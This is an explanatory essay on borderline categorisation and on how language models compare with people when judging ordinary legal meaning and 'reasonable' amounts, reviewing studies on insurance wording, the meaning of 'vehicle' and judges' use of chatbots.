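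A lower cut-off in the threshold model produces this pattern. The table shows what happens, with σ = 0.2, if the bar for "unethical" drops from 0.5 to 0.4:

| Fit with "unethical" (s) | Chance of rejection, c = 0.5 | Chance of rejection, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 99% |

The verdicts on clear cases hardly move, so a board that checked its consistency by looking at clear cases would notice very little.

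In one version of the dots task, the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, but their category of blue still widened. In another, the researchers asked people to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. The bonus reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. People who got only the instruction shifted more than people who got no instruction.

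Rare categories do not always widen. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of work, mostly on visual search, in which people become *less* willing to call an unclear item a target when targets are rare, and so miss more of them. An ethics board whose members see their job as searching for the occasional terrible proposal might therefore become less willing to call unclear proposals unethical.

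### Is a changed verdict a mistake?

Suppose a board member approves the itching plant in the morning but would reject it in the afternoon, with no new facts. The philosopher Diana Raffman thinks both verdicts can be permissible. As Verheyen and colleagues describe her view, there are several equally competent ways to apply a vague word, and a speaker may switch among them. Raffman's *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* treats order effects like those found with colours as part of how vague words work. In the model's terms, there is a range of acceptable cut-offs, none of which is the true one. Only borderline cases allow this freedom, so calling a fire engine green would still be wrong.

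Epistemicists disagree. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) describes their view as holding that vague words have absolutely sharp cut-offs, whether or not we can locate them. If they are right, the plant study either is unethical or isn't, and one of the two verdicts was false, even if nobody can ever tell which.

The two sides disagree about whether c has a true value that people can get wrong. Repeat surveys can't settle this, since both sides can accept every number above.

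Levari and colleagues say the shifts should not have happened, though they state in their methods section that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a borderline dot is blue. They base their argument on what a category is for, not on a hidden boundary. A shopper whose idea of a ripe banana widens when yellow ones run out is being sensible, but a police officer whose idea of assault widens to cover jaywalking when violence declines is not. This seems right, and it is compatible with Raffman. Two verdicts can each be a permissible use of "unethical" and still be unfair to the researcher who got the second one, because a board owes similar applications the same treatment. The people trying for the bonus had also accepted consistency as their goal, so they failed by their own standard.

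### Graded membership in language models

Researchers have also tested whether language models reproduce the gradient from typical to marginal members of a category. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports that earlier work found only a moderate correlation between models' typicality judgments and people's. It tested models in Italian by taking the examples of a category that people produced most and least readily, putting each into a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y", and checking which sentence the model rated more probable. Models did better when the gap between the two examples was wide. The accuracy of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose by almost 20% from the narrowest gaps to the widest. Borderline cases often involve narrow gaps, where models did worse.

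*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of Llama 3 70B, rather than the sentences it writes, to predict how similar people find two things, how they categorise them, and how they rate them on particular features. The predictions were less human-like for features that people judge by sight. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) includes a digitised version of McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 data, with typicality and certainty ratings for 449 of the items, so researchers can now run such comparisons on that data.

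These tests are mostly about s, the ranking of items. A model could rank every item as people do and still answer borderline cases quite differently, because its noise, σ, may be much smaller. If σ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the item with s = 0.6 gets a yes 98% of the time, and two answers to it differ 4% of the time instead of 43%. Wu and colleagues found sharply peaked answers like these across 50 models.

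The noise in a language model's answers also depends partly on its temperature setting. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", temperature plays the same role in the formula for its probabilities as the spread of the noise does in the logistic version of the threshold model. An operator can make a model change its answer more often by raising the temperature, without changing how it ranks the cases. The rate at which a model changes its answer is therefore poor evidence of how borderline a case is, unless researchers hold the temperature fixed and compare the rate across cases.

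An earlier case could also shift a model's later verdicts, because a model computes each answer from the whole conversation so far, including the cases it has already judged. Scoring isolated sentences can't reveal this effect, and the human results don't tell us its direction in models. A model might judge a new case by contrast with the previous ones, as people did with colours, or it might repeat the pattern of its earlier answers. A developer could easily adapt Levari's ethics task to test this by giving a model the 240 proposals in one conversation, with unethical ones becoming rare, then giving it each ambiguous proposal again in a fresh conversation and comparing the verdicts. Until a developer has done this for its own system, it is safer to judge each case in a new conversation.

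### A bias towards "no"

A model's verdict can also depend on which answer is phrased as "no". *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, where a rule conflicted with the better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This could reflect a moral preference for inaction, known as omission bias, or a tendency to say "no", which also favours inaction when the question is "should I do it?"

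In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues separated the preference for inaction from the tendency to answer no by rewording the questions so that the same physical action was sometimes the "yes" and sometimes the "no". To invent an example, one could ask whether a doctor should switch off a machine, or whether she should leave it on. The preference for inaction remained, and every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o also tended to answer no however the question was worded. People did not show this second tendency. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

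In the threshold model, a bias towards no means that the bar is too high for every question. Suppose the doctor's case is perfectly balanced, so that s = 0.5 for both "switch it off" and "leave it on", and the bar is at 0.6 with σ = 0.2. The answer to each question is then yes only 31% of the time. Someone who asks the first question will usually hear that the machine should stay on, and someone who asks the second will usually hear that it should not. A user who wants advice will probably ask only one of these questions, but a researcher can correct for the bias by asking both and combining the answers, as Dong and colleagues do with "permits" and "prohibits". The average of the yes rate for "switch it off" (31%) and the no rate for "leave it on" (69%) is 50%, which is the right answer for a balanced case.

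## Language models asked for the ordinary meaning of legal words

In 2024, a federal appeals court considered whether a contractor's insurance covered an injury on a trampoline he had set into the ground in a family's back garden. The policy covered injuries arising from his "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked a chatbot, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" Later that year, he asked the same question about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines, in a case about whether threatening people with a gun counts as physically restraining them. He reported both experiments in concurring opinions, which give one judge's own views and do not bind other courts.

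*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have also used chatbots to interpret the law. American judges have asked chatbots for facts about the world as well. In *Ross v. United States*, an animal-cruelty case about a dog in a hot car, Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and cited ChatGPT on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes how the majority replied with its own ChatGPT query and a third judge wrote separately about the risks of judges using AI.

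Newsom asked for a definition of "landscaping", and even a better model's definition may leave open whether installing a trampoline counts. The people in Tobia's survey who used a dictionary definition of "vehicle" still had to decide whether each object was one. Researchers have therefore mostly asked models about particular cases, where they can compare the answers with people's.

### What training text can show about a word

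Newsom argued for asking a chatbot because developers train models on an enormous amount of writing, "from the highest-minded to the lowest". He thought this lets a model predict how ordinary people use words in everyday life. In the second case, he more modestly gave chatbots an "auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other tools. Purushothama and colleagues call the stronger version of his argument the omniscience argument.

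A chatbot that answers a question about "landscaping" produces a likely continuation of the question. It doesn't look up the sentences that contain the word and summarise them, so it isn't a corpus search over a larger body of text. Purushothama and colleagues think that it probably imitates passages in which people explain words, such as dictionary entries, textbooks and forum posts about English. In that case, its answer reflects what people say about a word, which may differ from how they use it. Waldon and colleagues reject the assumptions that the training text is a sample of natural language use, that chatbots can summarise it accurately, that developers optimise chatbots to be right about ordinary language, and that chatbots are less biased than older tools.

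These objections weaken Newsom's explanation more than his proposal. Tobia's survey also collected what people say about a word, since "Is a bicycle a vehicle?" is a question about the word "vehicle". If a model repeated such opinions accurately, a court could use it as a cheap survey, however it worked internally. Purushothama and colleagues accept this possibility and treat it as something to test.

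In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) describe two problems with asking language models for the ordinary meaning of legal words. The first is a reliability gap, because models do not always give the same answer twice. The second is an epistemic gap, because even a consistent answer might not measure what people understand by the text. They argue that experiments cannot close the epistemic gap, since there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

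Arbel and Hoffman, who first proposed using models to interpret contracts, responded by testing them on a question with a known answer. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Members of the public were right about half the time (twice the rate expected from chance), practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

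This result is impressive, but it concerns what two particular parties wrote. The question of whether a trampoline is landscaping has no recorded answer to check against. The closest thing to a correct answer about ordinary meaning is a survey of ordinary speakers, which has the usual weaknesses of surveys.

### Four prompts for one survey

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) tried to reproduce Tobia's results for "vehicle" with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was already available and more accurate on most tests, but they expected it to favour the single best answer too strongly. They wanted the spread of answers, because a court often needs to know whether a second reading is plausible. They asked about each of Tobia's 25 objects 100 times at temperature 1, and treated the 100 answers as if they came from a sample of people.

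The researchers tried four prompts. In the first, they repeated Tobia's question and asked for a yes or no. GPT-3.5 answered yes all 100 times for eleven objects, and no all 100 times for three. It also said yes more than 85% of the time for a wheelchair, a toy car and a drone, though only 51%, 30% and 19% of people had called them vehicles. In the second prompt, the researchers told the model to define "vehicle" before classifying the object. This often improves a model's answers, but here it made them more extreme, with twelve objects at 100%.

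The other two prompts asked the model to estimate how people had answered. The third asked for the percentage of participants who answered yes. The model's individual estimates ranged from 0 to 100, and for nearly every object they averaged close to the middle. The fourth prompt replaced the percentages with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". This worked much better, perhaps because a model trained on text handles words for quantities better than numbers. The model still overestimated how many people said yes to toy cars, drones and roller skates.

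| Prompt | What GPT-3.5 did | p-value for the difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | All or nothing for 14 of 25 objects | 0.0054 |
| Define, then classify | More extreme still | 0.0018 |
| Estimate a percentage | Nearly every average close to the middle | 0.0019 |
| Estimate in seven phrases | Close to people, but too generous at the low end | 0.2798 |

The p-values come from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets of results came from the same distribution. In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) used the same test on a persona simulation. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered as 2,835 invented people with realistic demographics, to match the number of participants in Tobia's study. The p-value was 0.915, so the difference was not significant.

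A high p-value on this test is weaker evidence than it seems. The test starts with two sets of 25 percentages, one from people and one from the model. For any cut-off t, it finds the share of objects in each set with a yes rate of t or less, and then it takes the largest difference at any cut-off:

D = max over t of |F_people(t) − F_model(t)|

Here F(t) is the share of objects whose percentage is at or below t. The formula does not take into account which object each percentage belongs to. Suppose there were only three objects, and 97% of people said a truck was a vehicle, 67% said a bicycle was, and 5% said a pair of crutches was. If a model gave 5% for the truck, 67% for the bicycle and 97% for the crutches, D would be 0 and the test result would be a perfect match, because the three percentages are the same.

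With so few objects, the test can also miss large differences. When each set has 25 percentages, D must reach 0.40 for p to fall below 0.05. A model could put nine more objects above the 50% line than people do without the difference being significant. Kruse's p-value corresponds to a D of about 0.16, and the p-value for Engel and McAdams's best prompt corresponds to about 0.28, so Kruse's simulation came closer on this measure. A better check would compare the two percentages for each object and report the average gap. Engel and McAdams chart the objects side by side, and they warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

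Another problem is that they chose their fourth prompt after three others had failed on the same data. A prompt that fits "vehicle" may not fit "weapon" or "furniture", which Tobia also surveyed. Testing it on those words would show whether it works in general.

The models' training data may also have included Tobia's results. He published them in 2020, well before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and lawyers have discussed them widely. Engel and McAdams began their third and fourth prompts by stating that 2,835 participants had answered the question, a number that could have pointed the model to Tobia's article. Kruse addresses the concern about training data, among other objections, but the most convincing test would use words surveyed after the model's training had ended.

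The benchmark is also less precise than one would expect from 2,835 participants. Tobia divided them among ten terms and four methods, which leaves about 71 people for each combination. The percentages that Engel and McAdams reproduce are all multiples of 1/73, so about 73 people seem to have judged each object. When a group of that size splits evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

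### One question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on insurance claims instead of single nouns. They used the 138 stories and nine wordings described earlier, which gave them 18,630 answers. A reliable model would reach the same verdict on a story in all nine wordings, but this happened for only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of model and story. Nine coin tosses all come up the same about once in 256 tries, so deciding by coin toss would have produced about eight such pairs.

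Some models seem to favor a particular answer whatever the story, rather than answering at random. Three gave the same verdict on all 138 stories in the plain wording, and six did so on at least 127. For every story, a model that always answered yes, or picked option A when given options, would reach one verdict in five of the nine wordings and the opposite verdict in the other four. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split that way on 129 of the 138.

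GPT-4 did much better. The table shows the number of stories on which each model gave its majority verdict in nine, eight, seven, six or five of the wordings.

| Wordings that agreed | GPT-4 | Llama 70B (trained to follow instructions) | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 63 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 57 | 78 | 19 |
| 6 | 9 | 33 | 45 |
| 5 | 4 | 25 | 68 |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 stories, about half of them. Across all its answers, it departed from its majority verdict on a story about 18% of the time, compared with the 36% expected if it had flipped a coin for each answer.

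Four of the nine wordings caused two thirds of the minority verdicts, and three of those four used "disagree" or put a "not" in the statement being judged. Even without those four, the remaining five wordings all gave the same verdict in only a third of cases. The wording that changed GPT-4's probabilities the most was "do you disagree with the following statement: John is *not* covered by the insurance", which is hard for people too. The survey that supplied the human verdicts asked each participant one plain question about each story, so we can't tell how many people would have contradicted themselves across all nine wordings.

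Because a model could be consistently wrong, the researchers also compared each model's preference for "covered" over "not covered" with the share of people who said the claim was covered. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line fit to the model's preferences accounts for. GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the large Llama model 0.52, both with the plain wording. None of the other 13 models exceeded 0.27, even with the wording that gave it the best fit.

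They also found that GPT-4 would predict the majority verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because they used the human answers to set the threshold at which its preference counted as a yes. In an experiment with disputes that American courts had decided, Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most members of the public on 78% of items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority.

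The two sides draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Martínez thinks models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do, while Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that is wrong one time in six defeats its purpose. About one participant in five did not give the expected answer even on the insurance stories that the researchers thought were clear, and presumably more disagreed with the majority on the disputed ones. A participant picked at random would therefore match the majority roughly as often as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 may be as good a guide to the public's view as one member of the public, but a survey gives a court the answers of many people.

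### Tests of newer models

Apart from GPT-4, which dates from 2023, Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial stage on large amounts of text, because the omniscience argument depends on that stage. Their results test the argument fairly but are a poor guide to the chatbots that judges use now.

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider followed up in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) by comparing GPT-5's verdicts with newly collected human ones. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, changes in wording affected it relatively little, but its verdicts still didn't match people's well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos summarize this work similarly in *Speaking of Language* (2026). They write that the strongest commercial models are less sensitive to wording than small ones and agree with people to some extent, but sometimes give an implausible answer.

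Reasoning might even make a model's answers less like those of ordinary readers. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested models on classifying clauses in employment contracts. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which do. The study attributed the reasoning models' weaker results to their excessively critical handling of ambiguous legal terms. This was a task for lawyers, with correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary meaning. But most policyholders would not consider every possible reading of "accessory", and a model that does may give a stable answer that few people share.

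Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* compares language models with people on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from his data that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average of everyone's answers. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away from that average, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 24.1. Arbel and Hoffman cite these figures in the models' defence and ask critics what they are comparing the models with.

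Whether a model is accurate enough for a judge to use depends on what she would do otherwise. If she would rely on her own intuition, a model that misses the public's average answer by 20 points is no worse. But ordinary meaning concerns the public as a whole, and averaging many people's answers reduces the error. If one person misses the average by about 22 points, the average of 30 independent people should miss it by about four. Running one model 30 times does not reduce the error in the same way, because its runs tend to share the same mistake.

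### Do models waver where people do?

When people change their verdicts, they mostly do so on borderline cases, as the threshold model predicts. If language models changed their answers on the same cases, their sensitivity to wording would be useful, because a judge could treat a changed answer as a warning that the case is unclear. The evidence that they do is mixed and depends on whether researchers repeat the same question or reword it.

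Asking a language model the same question repeatedly reveals very little about whether people disagree on the answer. GPT-3.5 called a bicycle a vehicle in 100 of 100 runs, and did the same for the Second World War truck, although about a third of Tobia's participants said no to each. A judge who repeated either question would have seen no sign of that disagreement.

Rewording looks more promising. Choi had Claude 3.5 reword five contract disputes 2,000 times each and concluded that models' judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman used his reported figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict flipped. For two of the disputes, it flipped in at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the rewordings, and for a third, in 2–9%. For the other two, the ranges were 28–52% and 31–47%. The frequent flips in these two resemble the way people waver on close cases.

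However, five disputes are too few to establish it, and the flip rates don't show whether the two unstable disputes are the ones that divide people. Purushothama and colleagues also point out that Claude's versions sometimes changed the wording substantially, so the model may have been right to change some of its answers. The flip rate also depends on how researchers read the model's verdict. For one dispute, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that GPT-4.1 flipped at least 28% of the time according to its next-word probabilities, but at most 3.5% according to its stated confidence.

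The nine insurance wordings suggest a different process. In the threshold model, a wording that pushes a model towards "not covered" acts like a rise in the bar, b, that applies to every story:

P(covered) = Φ((s − c − b)/σ)

This example sets the bar at c = 0.5 and uses low noise, σ = 0.05, because models' answers usually vary less than people's. The table shows how often the model's answer is "covered" as b grows.

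| How well the claim fits the policy (s) | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (borderline) | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.9 (clear) | 100% | 100% | 2% |

If a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, that is a sign of a borderline case only if the wording has a small effect, because a large effect also reverses answers about clear cases. The effect was large for many of the 15 models. When the question changed from "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?", the number of stories that the original large Llama model judged "covered" changed by 44% of all the stories. Training the model to follow instructions did not reduce this difference.

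GPT-4 may be closer to the human pattern. Its answers were badly split on only 13 stories, where no more than six wordings produced the same answer. If these are also the stories that divided people most, its inconsistency resembles human disagreement. The researchers have released their results, so anyone could check this by comparing the number of wordings that produced a minority answer for each story with the story's disagreement score d.

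One of their examples suggests the match will be imperfect. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage when *water* suddenly escapes from an "internal source", and gives a burst pipe as an example. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly preferred "covered", with a gap of 0.85 between the probabilities of the two answers, so a judge looking for hesitation in its answer to the plain question would have found almost none.

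### Who chooses the wording?

On 133 of the 138 insurance stories, at least one of the nine wordings reversed GPT-4's usual verdict. A lawyer could try several wordings and show the court the one that helped. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping", and Pruss and Allen also warn of it in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). A judge could also change the answer by accident. Waldon and colleagues found that very slight changes to Newsom's own two questions, of a kind a judge could make without meaning to, led chatbots to opposite conclusions.

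Kruse proposes a bot with a locked prompt, so that nobody can adjust the question to suit their case. But somebody would still have to choose the prompt, and three of the four sensible prompts that Engel and McAdams tried gave misleading results. A locked prompt needs testing on many words before a court relies on it, and again whenever the developer replaces the model.

Arbel and Hoffman rely more on the opposing side. They say that a judge who asks a chatbot about a word should disclose the tool, the question and how much weight she gave the answer, so that the parties can challenge it on appeal. If she uses a model to work out what the parties to a particular contract intended, they want her either to tell the parties beforehand exactly which model and settings she will use or to appoint a neutral expert. In *Ross*, the majority and the dissent could respond to each other's queries because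 both had published them. Disclosure works less well when only one side can afford to run thousands of rewordings of a question, although this costs far less than a survey.

Waldon and colleagues propose that judges ask chatbots for arguments about what a text means, rather than for the meaning itself. A judge could ask for the best arguments for and against calling the installation of a trampoline landscaping, then check them against the policy, dictionaries and examples of real usage. A biased or unstable model does less harm in this role because the judge can reject a bad argument on its merits. The judge would still have to ask people to learn how many of them would call installing a trampoline landscaping.

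## How much is reasonable: numerical answers from people and models

Courts have to decide how much of something is enough, as well as yes-or-no questions such as whether a trampoline counts as landscaping. For example, the law may require only that a shop clean up a spill within a "reasonable" time, or that a landlord give "reasonable" notice before entering a flat.

Lawyers call this a standard, as opposed to a rule. A rule specifies in advance what complies, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or the requirement that an American president be at least thirty-five. A standard leaves that decision to whoever applies it. No statute sets a time limit, such as three minutes, for the shop to mop the floor, and a time that is reasonable on a quiet morning may be too long on a crowded afternoon. The shopkeeper may find out what the standard required only when a jury decides.

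Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco suggest in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* that no term is more widely used across legal doctrines than "reasonable". The American constitution forbids unreasonable searches, antitrust law forbids unreasonable restraints on trade, and negligence law requires the care that an ordinary, reasonable person would take. Tobia et al. (2025) note that other countries' laws use similar words. The word is popular because legislators can't specify the right amount of care for every situation, and "reasonable" covers the cases they didn't foresee. However, nobody knows exactly where the boundary is.

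### Between the average and the ideal

Legal theorists disagree about whether reasonable conduct is what people usually do or what they ought to do. In a 1932 case about tugboats, Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a precaution can be so important that a whole trade is at fault for neglecting it.

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether ordinary people combine the two ideas. In the last of three experiments, 217 people estimated thirteen quantities that matter in law. One group gave the average amount, a second the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth gave the "legally reasonable" amount, after reading a short explanation of how juries use the word. Two of the quantities show the usual pattern:

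| Mean answer | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Interest rate on a loan | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The average and ideal waits for a trial are 10.2 weeks apart. The legally reasonable wait is 7.6 weeks shorter than the average, or about 74% of the way from the average to the ideal. The corresponding figure for the interest rate is 63% (3.7 of 5.9 percentage points).

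The reasonable amount and the legally reasonable amount each fell between the average and the ideal for eleven of the thirteen quantities. In both exceptions for plain "reasonable", the amount was beyond the ideal. For example, people thought a car maker should ideally spend 22% of its profits on extra safety features, but called 32% reasonable. Averages and ideals together predicted the legally reasonable amounts much better than either did alone. For plain "reasonable", adding the averages to the ideals improved the prediction only slightly.

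Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is a hybrid concept, partly about what is common and partly about what is good. This is plausible, but his averages could also come from two groups of people, each using only one of these meanings. If a quarter of the respondents took "legally reasonable" to mean average and said 17.1 weeks, while the rest took it to mean ideal and said 6.9, the mean would be about 9.5 weeks, almost exactly what he found. The individual answers could distinguish these explanations, since two groups would produce two clusters.

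### Asking 26 models for the same amounts

Patel and colleagues used Tobia's thirteen quantities and added twelve more, including the length of a traffic stop and the time a twelve-year-old can stay home alone. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half for the reasonable amount and the others for the ideal. They then asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount, 20 times each at temperature 1, which produced 520 answers per quantity. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Both people and models were to imagine that they were judging in a legal setting. The researchers removed extreme answers and compared the rest with three tests:

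- The Brown–Forsythe test compares spread, using how far each answer lies from the median of its group.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Engel and McAdams also used, measures the largest gap, D, between the two distributions. Here it compares answers about one quantity at a time, so it can't mix up different objects.
- The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means that neither group tends to answer higher.

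After a correction for running each test 25 times, spread differed significantly on 20 quantities, the overall distribution on 23 and the direction on 19. The closest matches were weeks of construction delay and the number of inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them, and no test found a significant difference on either. The worst matches were the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation (D = 0.78) and lawyers' hourly fees for work for a charity (D = 0.75). On both, the model's answer was higher in about 94% of comparisons.

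These tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences, so the size of a difference is more informative than its statistical significance. The tests treat the 520 answers as if each came from a different respondent, but when a model gives the same answer 20 times, the last 19 add little information.

That measure gives some support to Patel and colleagues' main conclusion, that models track people's typical answers fairly well. One side, either people or models, gave the higher answer in at least 80% of comparisons for only four of the 25 quantities. Patel and colleagues also say that no model average or median was wildly different from the human one, but this is hard to accept for detention, where the median was 10 days for people and 90 for models.

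### Longer detentions and less spending on safety

The models' errors did not all look random. Patel and colleagues found that models tended to favour the government and, less clearly, corporations.

| Quantity | People's median | Models' median | Chance that the model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 79% |
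| Detention before deportation | 10 days | 90 days | 94% |
| Car maker's profits spent on safety | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that a polluter pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months | 78% |

The models' answers also gave the police twice as long as people's answers did to track a suspect by GPS without a warrant. But the models gave lower limits than people for what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, how many data breaches were acceptable at a technology company, and how far a builder could go over budget. The models' answers were more favourable to government on four of the five quantities that directly concern official power, but the evidence about corporations is more mixed.

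Factors other than a preference for the powerful could also explain these answers. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final deportation order, so models may have repeated that number. They may also have better information than the public about what lawyers charge. Tobia's participants put a legally reasonable fee at $76 an hour. If models answer with what is usual or lawful while people answer partly with what is right, the models' answers will often seem to favor institutions, because institutions set the usual terms. Also asking the models for average and ideal amounts would help test this.

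Patel and colleagues also asked which groups of people the models' answers resembled. They put all 25 answers on a common scale, treated each set as a list of 25 numbers, and compared the models' lists with each group's using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Groups compared | Similarity to models, first group | Similarity to models, second group |
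|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.702 | 0.695 |
| White and non-white people | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Aged 45 or over and under 45 | 0.706 | 0.691 |
| With and without a bachelor's degree | 0.706 | 0.687 |

The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates, but the differences were small. The largest was for education, where a randomly drawn graduate profile would match a model better than a randomly drawn non-graduate profile about 57% of the time. For gender, the figure was about 53%. The human groups differed significantly on only three quantities. One was lawyers' fees, for which graduates gave higher figures and every family of models was closer to the graduates' answers.

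The researchers call these findings preliminary. About 74% of the people who estimated reasonable amounts were white and fewer than 3% were under 25, and the researchers plan to recruit more people from groups with few participants. Their results conflict with earlier findings that chatbots lean left, but they didn't ask participants about politics and acknowledge that the sample may have been unusually liberal. The comparison uses only one sample, so it doesn't show how models would compare with people in other countries.

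### When a standard becomes a single number

Models usually varied less than people. Patel and colleagues measured this with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the answers and their median. If it is zero, at least half the answers are identical. The deviation for the price of a demonstration permit was $75 for people and zero for models, most of which said $50. For the length of a traffic stop, the deviation was three minutes for people and zero for models. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, models almost always said 24 hours.

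The researchers report this measure for 22 quantities, and models varied less than people on 13, equally on four and more on five. Models' answers about detention, for example, had a deviation of 60 days, compared with 8 for people. These figures combine 26 models, so part of the spread comes from differences between models, and someone who uses only one would probably see less variety. Models' verdicts on whether someone broke a rule are also unusually uniform.

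A model can get the median right and still be badly wrong about the spread. Suppose five jurors would accept a minimum of 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours' notice from a landlord, and the landlord gave 12. Two of the five would accept that, so the disagreement score is 0.96. A model that answers 24 hours every time matches the jurors' median, but it predicts that all five would reject 12 hours, which gives a disagreement score of 0. A second model doubles every juror's number, so its median of 48 hours is wrong, but anyone who discovers the doubling can halve its answers and recover the jurors' views. The first model's answers can't be corrected this way because they contain no information about how the jurors differ.

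Similarly, a tenant or landlord who asks the first model for advice gets a definite number and doesn't learn that a jury might accept less or demand more. A company that relied on the number would be treating a standard as a rule.

The survey can't show whether models also ignore circumstances, which would be a more serious failure. Its question about landlords doesn't specify whether the visit is to stop a flood or repaint a wall. People's answers may vary partly because they imagined different visits, while the models may all have answered as if the visit were routine. A model that gives 24 hours as reasonable notice for painting and one hour for a flood treats the standard as flexible, even if it gives the same pair of answers every time. Researchers could test for this by changing the facts in the question.

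### A simulated reasonable person

Yonathan Arbel, who worked with Hoffman to test models on contracts, thinks judges could use models to learn how ordinary people judge reasonableness. He relies more on how a model's answers change than on the answers themselves. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), he gave models different versions of a story in separate sessions, so that they judged each version without having seen the other. He then checked whether changing the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

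His first test repeated a negligence experiment from Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021). Participants judged people who had failed to take a precaution before an accident. The stories varied in whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and in whether it cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under the Hand formula, a well-known legal test, skipping a precaution that costs less than that harm is negligent. Arbel used seven models, with and without invented personas, and collected about 5,500 judgments.

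| Increase in the negligence score | People | Models without personas | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common instead of rare | 4.98 | 8.50 | 9.71 |
| Precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 6.75 | 4.41 |

Common practice (what others do) affected people's answers far more than cost, whose effect was not statistically significant. With personas, six of the seven models also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. The effect of common practice was about 4.5 times the effect of cost for people, but only 2.2 times for models with personas and 1.3 times for models without. Personas brought the models' effect of cost closer to that of people, but moved their effect of common practice further away.

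This result is compatible with Tobia's finding that ideals matter, because a person can have an ideal of careful behaviour without calculating costs and benefits. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) thinks the later evidence counts against both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test, and supports a standard between common practice and the ideal.

Arbel also repeated studies of consent and of contracts with hidden fees. In the hidden-fee study, a consumer finds that the fine print allows a $2.99 charge despite a promise of no fees. All eight models gave their highest ratings to whether a court would enforce the fee, lower ratings to whether the consumer had really agreed to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. People with and without legal training gave the same order, so the order doesn't show which group the models resemble more. The scores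 of five models were closer to those of the untrained group, but eight coin tosses would give at least five heads 36% of the time.

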